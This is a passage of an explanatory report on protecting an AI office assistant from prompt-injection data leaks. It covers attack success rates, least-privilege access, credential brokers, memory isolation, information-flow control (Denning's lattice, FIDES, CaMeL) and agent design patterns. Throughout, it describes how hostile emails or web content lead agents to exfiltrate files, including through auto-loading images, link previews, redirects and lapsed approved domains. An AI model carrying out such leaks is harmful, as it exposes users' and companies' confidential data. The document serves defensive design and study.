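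$p$ should cover the whole chain, from a message arriving to data leaving, in a system like the one being assessed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks in chat, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The chat figure would therefore be wrong for the office assistant. $p$ may also be above zero even when no test attack succeeds. Willison reports a test of Anthropic's coding agent in which all 720 attempts failed, but a system with a true $p$ of 0.1 per cent would produce the same result about half the time if the attempts were independent.

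Independence means that the result of one message doesn't change the chances of the next. If messages aren't independent, the true chance of a leak can be higher or lower than the formula's answer. Suppose that one wording in 100 always works on the assistant and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it every week for a year has a 1 per cent chance of success, rather than the 41 per cent the formula gives. An attacker who tries a new wording each week has a chance close to the formula's answer.

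An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises during the year. David C expects attackers to need this kind of refinement, and advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by 14 researchers that Willison summarises, gives good evidence that refinement works. It tested 12 published defences. For most, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

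OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. If the office attacker found an equally effective message, the chance of a leak within four weeks would be $1-0.5^4$, or about 94 per cent, however low $p$ had been before. The message may also work against every other employee who uses the same assistant. The yearly figure therefore can't set an upper limit on the risk, and is best used to compare designs under the same assumptions.

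### The size of the loss

A company also needs to know how much a single leak could release. A simple measure is the number of records the agent can reach in one task. The mail summary concerns only the night's messages, but the assistant keeps its full access, so it can reach 25,000 records (20,000 messages and 5,000 files). The company should count the 200 confidential files separately.

If every successful message released all the confidential files the assistant could reach, the expected number of files released in a year would be

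$$52 \times p \times N$$

where $N$ is the number of reachable confidential files. The formula counts a file twice if it leaks twice. With $p$ at 1 per cent and $N$ at 200, the result is 104. If the assistant could open only a folder with ten confidential files, the result would be 5.2. Cutting $p$ to one twentieth would lower the average equally, but an attacker who learns can raise $p$ again. The smaller folder still limits each leak to ten files.

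A count of records doesn't measure how sensitive each one is, so the assessor should separately list any item that could do serious harm by itself, such as a password. OpenAI also recommends asking what the agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. The office assistant can send a confidential file without any such decision. If the company required approval for every outgoing message, the assistant could draft emails but not send them without approval. An image that loads automatically in its reply could still carry data out.

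## Limiting what the system can read

An assistant can't send data it can't read, no matter what an attacker writes. The principle of least privilege relies on this. Designers apply the principle through several decisions, starting with whose identity the assistant uses.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Under delegated identity, the user signs in and the agent receives a token that lets it act as that user. The alternative is to give the agent its own account, often called a service account.

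The office assistant uses delegated identity, so employees can't use it to open files they couldn't already open, and the company doesn't have to set up new permissions. But the assistant has all of the employee's access, and the drive's log may not show whether the employee or the assistant opened a file.

A service account can have far less access than any employee, and its reads appear under its own name. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that industry guidance favours separate identities, but that a fixed set of permissions large enough for every task exceeds what any one task needs. Sharing the account makes this worse, because an account that serves 50 employees needs access to the files of all 50, and any of them could ask the system for a colleague's files.

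The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises companies to let a model reach only what it needs and only what its user may see. For an agent with its own account, the readable data would then be

$$R = U \cap A \cap T$$

where $U$ is what the user may read, $A$ is what the agent's account may read, and $T$ is what the current task needs. Most companies already maintain $U$. $T$ is the hardest to determine, because it changes with every request.

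### Why the user's own permissions are too broad

An employee's permissions cover a whole job, but a request to an assistant may need only one file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis which found that accounts on cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Unused permissions do little harm if the person who holds them ignores strange requests, but an agent may act on such a request within seconds.

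The same paper gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of broad token gives the assistant about 40 tools that work on all the repositories its user can open. Sixteen of those tools can make changes.

Oversharing widens the gap. Microsoft has observed that staff save important files without checking who can open the folder, and that some prefer sharing with large groups to naming individuals. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes a personnel site that was open to everyone in the company. People might not notice such a site when they have to navigate to it themselves. Copilot makes the user's existing access much easier to use, though it grants no new access. The employee may never have heard of some of the office assistant's 200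 confidential files, but a trap could still obtain them.

The remedy is to find and revoke the broad permissions, though Microsoft warns that this may disrupt the work of people who relied on them. In the meantime, an administrator can use Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that Microsoft (2026) extended in July to keep chosen sites out of Copilot and Microsoft 365 search. It protects only the sites that have been listed.

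### Granting access for one task and withdrawing it

Surapani and colleagues point out that least privilege applies at several levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, which object or recipient a call specifies, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools exist but, by default, don't authorise each call. Under such a framework, an agent with permission to use a mail-reading tool could read one message or 20,000.

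*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) demonstrates a narrower grant with a prototype called AgentSentry. A user asks a phone agent to register for an app, which requires a code sent by email. AgentSentry lets the agent read mail only from the app's domain, and only for a short time. The email with the code also contains an instruction to forward it to an attacker. AgentSentry blocks the forwarding, and the agent completes the registration. The limit on reading did not keep the instruction out, because it came from an expected sender. The agent's lack of permission to send mail stopped this leak, and the limit on reading would have kept the rest of the mailbox out of reach.

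An assistant's access also has to end when it is no longer needed. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each use of a permission from removing the permission afterwards. An assistant can pass every check and still have access on Friday that it needed only on Monday. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes leases, under which extra access expires automatically, though it is still unclear how well this works in practice.

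Access can be hard to withdraw completely. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a sub-agent may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a stored result can remain after the system loses access to its source. The assistant's context is one such result, so the company has to end the session as well as revoke the assistant's access to the drive.

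Granting narrow access takes time, because someone has to decide what each task needs. Asking users to write the rules in advance does not reliably solve this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. The participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 actions outside the assigned task went ahead, including 133 that participants had approved when asked.

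*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts users' permission choices. The model was right 94.4 per cent of the time when it was confident, but only 66.9 per cent of the time for users with no history. Even perfect predictions would reproduce users' habits, including any habit of granting too much access.

### Checking permissions before text enters the context

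Many assistants search an index of company documents and copy the best matches into the model's context. The system should check permissions after the search but before copying the matches, because the model can repeat or paraphrase anything in its context. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that checking the user's identity before the search is not enough, and describes newer designs that check the retrieved content again before the model receives it.

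Microsoft's Copilot uses an organisation-wide index but returns only results that the user already has permission to open. This prevents one employee's question from retrieving another employee's private files, but it does not stop a trap in the employee's own mailbox, because the employee has permission to open everything the trap targets.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) proposes that text should enter the context only if everyone involved in the exchange, including the recipient, may read it. When the office assistant drafts a reply to a supplier, it could use a contract that the company has shared with the supplier, but not an internal confidential file, however reasonable the supplier's request sounded. If the employee reviews drafts, the assistant could ask for consent to use more.

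The rule deprives the assistant of useful background. An internal note on pricing might help it write a better reply even if the reply didn't quote the note, but the rule excludes the note. The rule works only if the permission lists are correct and the message goes only to the recipients whose permissions the software checked.

A language model is a poor choice for checking permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a model-based filter for role permissions, which reached 85 per cent accuracy, and concluded that this was too low for deployment. Ordinary software can look up permissions in a list without guessing.

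What an assistant can read also depends on where the index is stored. Microsoft, writing about competitors' assistants, distinguishes connectors that query Microsoft's services live from connectors that copy data into the vendor's own index. Microsoft checks permissions at the time of each live query. A copied index may keep returning a file after its owner has restricted it, unless the vendor also keeps the permissions up to date.

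### Sensitivity labels as access rules

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "confidential" that staff or software attach to a file. Labels let a company use one rule to stop an AI system from reading any file marked confidential. According to a 2024 Microsoft document, Copilot does not return files encrypted by Microsoft's labelling system unless the user has the right to view them.

That rule would not help the office assistant, because the employee is allowed to view all 200 files. The company needs a stricter rule that stops the assistant from reading files labelled confidential, even when its user can. The employee would then have to look up figures in those files by hand or request an exception.

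Missing labels are the main weakness. If staff had correctly labelled 95 per cent of the confidential files, the assistant could still read the other ten. A label on the original also doesn't protect an unlabelled copy in an email attachment. Labels that stay with data after the assistant has read it are part of information-flow control, which determines where the data may go next.

### Keeping credentials out of the context

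A leaked password or key can give an attacker access to other systems long after the task has ended. Still, many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). The coding assistant that leaked live passwords during a code review found them in such variables.

The alternative is a broker, a separate program that holds the keys. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes one that gives the agent permission for a narrow action. When the agent requests that action, the broker performs it with a key the agent never sees. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar program that handles requests from healthcare agents and also limits their destination, size and frequency.

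Most of the evidence for brokers comes from their designers. Jin and colleagues present a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of its authors' product on their own systems. In that test, the agent completed a call to a service without holding a reusable key, and unrelated sites received no key.

A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the access. If it will fetch any file on request, a trap can get the assistant to request a confidential one, so the broker needs the same per-task limits as any other tool. The broker also holds every key, so it is an attractive target. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens tied to a single task, which give a thief less time and less access.

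None of this protects credentials in ordinary correspondence. An assistant that reads a mailbox will also read any one-time codes and password-reset links in it, and any passwords that colleagues have sent.

### Separating memory between users and tasks

Data saved in memory that persists between sessions can bypass every control on files and mail. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie stored memories to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service for developers, stores all memories together and separates them by identifiers for the user, agent, session and application. This separation works only if the developer's software supplies the right identifiers each time.

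Shared memory can leak data without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods, saves them in shared notes, and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work to a colleague who asks what the group is doing.

Strict separation prevents this, but then each user's agent has to learn everything for itself. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents share reusable experience and keep personal preferences private. That would fail in the research group, because the secret was a reusable method and agents would therefore share it.

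Separating memory by account also leaves one user's tasks connected. If the office assistant summarises a confidential file and saves the summary, a later mail task can read the summary without access to the drive. Giving each task its own memory prevents this, but the employee then has to repeat instructions.

The same problem arises when several agents work on one request. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a method that checks whether information is appropriate for the next agent before passing it on. In simulations, one version of the method reduced the average number of inappropriate items that reached compromised agents from 2.90 to 0.99. Another version kept 84.4 to 98.8 per cent of the usefulness of an unprotected system.

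### Choosing the data before reading untrusted content

All these controls depend on a decision about what the task needs. If an agent makes that decision after reading a stranger's message, the message can influence it, so several research systems make the decision before reading any such message.

An early example comes from Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*. Their design uses two language models. The first, the minimiser, sees the user's task and data but nothing from the outside party, and selects the data that the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and sees only that selection. In symbols, the reply is

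$$A\big(q,\; t,\; M(t, U)\big)$$

where $q$ is the outsider's question, $t$ is the task, $U$ is all the user's data, $M$ is the minimiser and $A$ is the second model. Since $q$ is not an input to $M$, no question can enlarge the selection, though the user can approve an extra item.

The researchers tested the design on 20 invented people, each with up to 26 items of personal information, in tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The attacks invented circumstances that seemed to justify disclosure. The results for Gemini Ultra, on the easier part of the test, were:

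| Measure | Ordinary agent | AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Private data withheld, no attack | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Private data withheld, under attack | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Needed data shared, no attack | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Needed data shared, under attack | 98.2% | 87.3% |

The protection reduced usefulness by about ten percentage points. The models are now old and current ones resist such attacks better, but keeping $q$ away from the minimiser helps regardless of the model, although the quality of the selection still depends on it. When the researchers described only the general area of the task, such as "health care", the share of private items that the minimiser wrongly let through rose from about 10 to 43 per cent. Short profiles are also far easier to sort than 25,000 messages and files.

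*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts tool calls instead of selecting data directly. A rule might allow a mail search only for messages from one sender. A language model drafts the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. A separate program uses logic to check whether each change would narrow or widen the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect automatically, but any that widen them need approval. Hostile text may fool the model that drafts the rules, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

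On AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little loss of usefulness. On a second suite, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In these tests, every widening was approved automatically, so the results did not depend on a careful reviewer. With human review, the rate on AgentDojo was zero, and only 6 per cent of changes needed a decision. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent covers only tool calls. It would not stop a leak through an image address in the assistant's reply.

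*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its design caps permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and sub-agents can receive only part of those permissions.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much predicting the permissions an agent needs from the task description can reduce exposure. The test used 100 tasks at a fictional company and 15 permissions, weighted by risk. Compared with granting all 15, limiting permissions by the employee's department removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted exposure. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4 per cent.

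But the combined system denied a necessary permission in 23 of the 100 tasks, and Noyan had set a limit of under 10 per cent for practical use. The 84.4 per cent also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. Permission to read databases accounted for about a third of the remaining weighted excess. Noyan proposes splitting this permission by the sensitivity of the data, which would require reliable labels.

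*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can leak data even when the system selects the right data for the task, if the rest remains within reach. In the tests, a website's form asked for information that the user had not supplied for the task. The agent could find it elsewhere, such as in the user's account history, and often looked for it. The form contained no hidden text or hostile instructions. Across six models, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37 per cent.

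When the agents were told to use only authorised sources, task success fell to 30 per cent, and 77 per cent of the successful tasks still disclosed something unauthorised. Only about 7 tasks in 100 therefore succeeded without a leak. A designer should block access to unauthorised sources, since an agent told not to use them can still open them.

### The office assistant with one thread

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise a thread of 12 messages. The employee opens the thread, and the mail program issues a token that can read only those 12 messages. Ordinary software sets this limit before the model reads any of the thread.

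| Data the assistant can reach | Original set-up | One thread | Whole mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20,000 | 12 | 20,000 |
| Files on the drive | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidential files among them | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The expected number of confidential files lost from the drive is now zero, whatever the attack success rate. A hostile message elsewhere in the mailbox can't affect the task either, because the assistant never reads it. The remaining risk is a hostile message inside the thread, which could expose at most 12 messages. If its author took part in the whole conversation, they already have most of them.

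This limit is inconvenient when the employee asks whether the thread agrees with the signed contract. The assistant can't open the drive, so the employee has to add the contract by hand, which gives the assistant access to one file instead of 5,000.

The limit would fail if the model chose the thread by searching for a subject line, since anyone can send a message with the same subject. It would also fail if the assistant kept notes from earlier tasks, or if the token remained valid after the summary was finished.

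### When the task needs the whole mailbox

The assistant can answer some requests that seem to need every message by reading only a subset. If the employee asks for a list of this year's complaints from known suppliers, the mail server can first select messages by sender and date, and the assistant then reads only those. A request to find every promise the employee has made and not kept can't be narrowed this way, because a promise could be in any message.

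For that task the assistant can still reach all 20,000 messages, including thousands from strangers. The company can deny it access to the drive, which protects the 200 confidential files except for any copies attached to emails. The company can also hold the keys in a broker, end access when the task is finished, and prevent the assistant from saving what it read. These measures protect other data, but a trap in one message can still leak the contents of another.

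A system can split its reading between agents with different access. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a scheduling assistant in which an isolated agent reads an untrusted email and returns only a list of suggested times. A second agent has access to the user's calendar but never sees the email's text.

The company could adapt this by giving each message to a fresh, isolated reader that can return only a yes or no and a date. A hostile message could make its reader give a wrong answer, but that reader would have no other messages to leak. Ordinary software would collect the answers and show the employee the original messages.

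Reading each message separately takes 20,000 readings, and no reader can tell whether a later message fulfilled the promise, so the employee would have to check the candidates. Letting the readers return free text would make the results more useful, but it would also let a stranger's words reach whatever model processed them next. If the company instead lets one model read the whole mailbox in a single context, one successful trap can reach all 20,000 messages. Limits on reading can no longer contain the leak, so the company has to control where the assistant can send the messages.

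## Controlling where data may go

The simplest way to control where an assistant sends data is to restrict an outbound channel, for example with a list of approved websites. Such a restriction treats all data alike. With information-flow control, software instead labels data and enforces rules on where data with each label may go. It can let the office assistant send a contract to the supplier who signed it, but not to a stranger.

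### Approved destinations and fixed recipients

A list of approved destinations limits an agent to websites or addresses that an administrator has chosen. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a setting for this, which can also limit the types of web request the agent makes. The list blocks a leak to an attacker's own server even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions.

A list of approved addresses is less useful when one of them can pass data on to an attacker. ForcedLeak used an approved domain whose registration had lapsed, and PromptArmor got data out of Claude Cowork through an approved file service. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many legitimate websites redirect visitors to other addresses, so software that checks only the first domain may approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. A strict list also blocks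 much of the web, and OpenAI says frequent warnings can train people to click through them.

For email, the company can have ordinary software set the recipient. The software could address the assistant's overnight summary to the employee and ignore any other address the model generated. A hostile message could then distort the summary but not redirect it. Data could still leave after delivery if the employee's mail program loaded an outside image, as in the Copilot Cowork flaw, or automatically forwarded the message. This restriction would also prevent the assistant from answering a supplier unless the employee chose the recipient.

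### Links and images that load by themselves

A model can send data out through images and links that load automatically, because the address itself can carry data. In May 2023, Microsoft stopped Bing's chat service from loading outside images, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added its first check on addresses that December, but left it out of the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

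Other software can also load a link that the assistant writes. Willison (2024) points out that chat services fetch previews of links in messages, so an assistant can cause an outside request just by posting a link in a company chat. An app that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages.

Blocking all outside links and images would make an assistant less useful, so OpenAI's 2026 safeguard allows some of them. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if that exact address is in the record. A newly created address containing someone's private data is unlikely to be there. If an address is not in the record, OpenAI either blocks it and tells the agent to try another way, or shows the user what information would be sent and asks for confirmation. The Atlas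 browser and ChatGPT's Deep Research feature use the same mechanism.

Checking the exact address is stricter than checking the domain, but Embrace The Red warns that small amounts of information can still leak and that some of OpenAI's developers may not apply the check in their products. The safeguard also covers only data in the address, so it wouldn't stop the office assistant from attaching a confidential file to an email.

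### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that switches off many outbound channels at once. It became available on enterprise plans in February 2026, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company designed it for people with unusual security needs, such as executives and security teams.

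In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also disables Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and prevents code written in its Canvas workspace from using the network. These restrictions do not depend on recognising an attack, so they still hold when hostile text has altered the model's behaviour.

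OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the risks that remain when the mode is on. Hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Codex keeps its network access, and users can still share conversations. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and an app that can write may send data out. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable a write action unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see its effects. It considers read actions in trusted apps less risky, although they can supply the data for a leak. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat.

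A similar setting would suit the office assistant when the employee wants a figure from a confidential file, because that task needs no outbound channel. The assistant couldn't use the setting while answering a supplier.

### Denning's lattice model

Information-flow control is much older than AI agents. Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls governed who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards. A program with permission to read a secret could copy it into a file that anyone could open.

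Denning's model gives every file, variable and user a security class. When a program combines data from several sources, the result belongs to the combined class of those sources. The program may send the result to a destination only if

$$A_1 \oplus A_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus A_n \rightarrow B$$

where $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the classes of the sources, $\oplus$ combines classes, $B$ is the class of the destination, and the arrow means that information in the class on the left may flow to the class on the right. In one of Denning's examples, the classes are combinations of "medical", "financial" and "criminal". A report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to a destination cleared for both.

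The classes form a lattice, which means any two have a single least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. If data may go from A to B and from B to C, it may also go from A to C. A sequence of steps is therefore secure if each step is secure, so software can check an agent's actions one at a time.

Denning's 1976 model gives each object one class, while current systems for agents usually use two labels. The confidentiality label shows who may receive the data, and the integrity label shows whether an untrusted person could have influenced it. *SPA* (2026) traces confidentiality rules to the Bell–LaPadula model and integrity rules to the Biba model.

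Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the confidentiality label as a set of permitted readers, and the integrity label as trusted or untrusted. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the readers of two items, the readers of anything derived from both are

$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y$$

A message may go to a set of recipients $Q$ only if $Q \subseteq R$, where $R$ is the set of people who may read everything the message draws on. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.

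It is hard to determine which parts of a model's context affected its answer. The cautious approach is to give the answer the combined label of the whole context, even if most of it had no effect.

### A permitted reply and a blocked transfer

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to use the signed contract to answer a supplier's question about a delivery date. The company has shared the contract with its own legal team and the supplier. Costa and colleagues normally treat the user's request as trusted and public, so the request adds no restriction.

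| Step | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Anyone | Trusted |
| The mail tool returns the supplier's email | Employee, supplier | Untrusted |
| The email joins the context | Employee, supplier | Untrusted |
| The drive returns the contract | Employee, legal team, supplier | Trusted |
| The assistant drafts a reply from both | Employee, supplier | Untrusted |
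| The assistant asks to send it to the supplier | The supplier is a permitted reader, so the software sends it | Untrusted |

Now suppose the employee asks the model to summarise a new email from a stranger, and the email contains a trap. The model follows the trap's instructions and opens a confidential file that only the employee and the finance director may read.

| Step | Permitted readers | Integrity |
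|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Anyone | Trusted |
| The mail tool returns the stranger's email | Employee, stranger | Untrusted |
| The email joins the context | Employee, stranger | Untrusted |
| The drive returns the confidential file | Employee, finance director | Trusted |
| The assistant drafts a message from both | Employee | Untrusted |
| The assistant asks to send it to the stranger | The stranger is not a permitted reader, so the software blocks it | Untrusted |

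The software doesn't need to recognise the trap, so rewording the stranger's email wouldn't change the result. Both outgoing messages are untrusted, but this rule checks only confidentiality. The supplier's email could therefore have manipulated the reply, but the reply could contain only information the supplier was already allowed to read.

The labels can also block ordinary work. A summary of the night's mail draws on messages from many senders, and the employee may be the only person allowed to read them all. In that case, the assistant can't write to anyone else until it starts a new context.

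Integrity rules cause a similar problem. If the company forbade untrusted text from ever influencing important actions, such as payments or deletions, an assistant that had opened one outside email could no longer take any of them. *APPA* (2026) describes the agent as permanently stranded, because each step can make the labels more restrictive but never less. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

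### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system whose name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose the employee asks for the contract to go to the address in the supplier's latest email. A system like CaMeL would proceed as follows:

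1. A privileged model receives the employee's request but no outside text. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls and how their results fit together.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it with tags that record its source and permitted readers.
3. The program passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model extracts the address, and the interpreter tags the address as coming from the email.
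4. Before the interpreter sends the contract, it runs the company's policy for the mail tool. The policy is a Python function that examines the proposed call and its tags, then allows or denies the call.

If the email is a forgery, its text can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the email. But the quarantined model may still return the forger's address, and the contract would then go to the forger unless the policy blocks the call. The policy can do so because the address came from an untrusted source, or because its owner isn't a permitted reader of the contract.

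CaMeL therefore relies on two protections. Separating the models stops outside text from choosing which tools the program may use, and the policy controls what data goes into each call.

Reports agree that CaMeL stops attacks but differ on how many tasks it can complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo test suite with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a completion rate of 67 per cent, but its reference for CaMeL lists a different paper, so this figure is weak evidence.

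*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower rate. It tests an adapted version of CaMeL on 629 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks, about 30 per cent. SecureClaw, the researchers' own system, completed 59. The researchers had an interest in their system doing well, and their adaptation may have reduced CaMeL's score. None of these figures includes a matching run without protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

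### How FIDES hides untrusted data

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. Its planner chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance.

1. The planning model starts with the user's request, so its context is trusted.
2. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the context. The planner sees the data if this wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive. Otherwise, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
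3. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing what it contains. It can also ask an isolated model to extract or summarise something from it, and the answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.
4. If the planner needs the contents to decide what to do next, it can open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label, which may prevent later actions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels of the call and its arguments. A rule for email might require a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient, but allow untrusted text in the body.

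FIDES can also restrict the isolated model to answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The policy may let the planner act on the answer, because one bit has little room for hostile instructions.

The formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the company's stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let $g$ be the combined effect of a particular sequence of agent actions. Then

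$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means that an outsider sees no difference. If the confidential files had contained something else, the same actions would have produced the same public result.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares it with an ordinary agent, with and without policy checks. The last four columns give the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

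| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers produced the attack counts themselves after inspecting each apparent success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers judged that these were not real injections. By their count, hiding data prevented most attacks, but only the policy checks reduced the number to zero.

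For office work, the closest match to the assistant in this example, full protection reduced task completion by 16 percentage points, compared with about 46 points for banking. The right actions depended on data the agent had to read first in 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 5 per cent of the office tasks. The policy forbids an agent from paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file. A better model can reduce the other failures. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41 per cent.

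Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to comparing protected agents with agents that act freely, because in practice a company may require a person to approve every important action of an unprotected agent. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed for the tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an unprotected agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, while FIDES needed 18.8.

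Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid forbidden actions. Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for the ordinary agent. Labels therefore help most where a company would otherwise ask for approval every time.

### Six design patterns

A company can separate planning from untrusted text without building a complete labelling system. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns, all designed to stop untrusted text from triggering a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

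| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open | Suggested for an email and calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't use anything it retrieves | No |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Outside text can alter what goes into a call | Yes |
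| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a limited answer | A document can cause a false answer about itself | No |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only through variable names | The contents of a variable may be false | Yes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Outside text can alter the data the program uses | Yes |
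| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in retrieved material can remain | No |

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern, and FIDES develops the dual LLM pattern. Both also label data, because the patterns alone may not stop a leak that uses an expected tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can still change what the boss receives, even though it can't add a recipient.

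The risk of a leak depends mainly on who chooses the recipient and the data. The plan-then-execute pattern works well if the employee specifies both. If the plan takes an address from an incoming email, the company also needs to check that address. Map-reduce, which gives each message its own isolated reader, suits the search for unkept promises.

### Newer systems

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds a check before CaMeL's program starts. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests rules on every path, such as a ban on direct messages to untrusted recipients. If a path breaks a rule, the system shows the planner which one, and the planner tries to repair the program. This catches a bad plan before the assistant has opened any files. But the method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. While the program runs, CaMeL still has to check anything that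 depends on the actual data.

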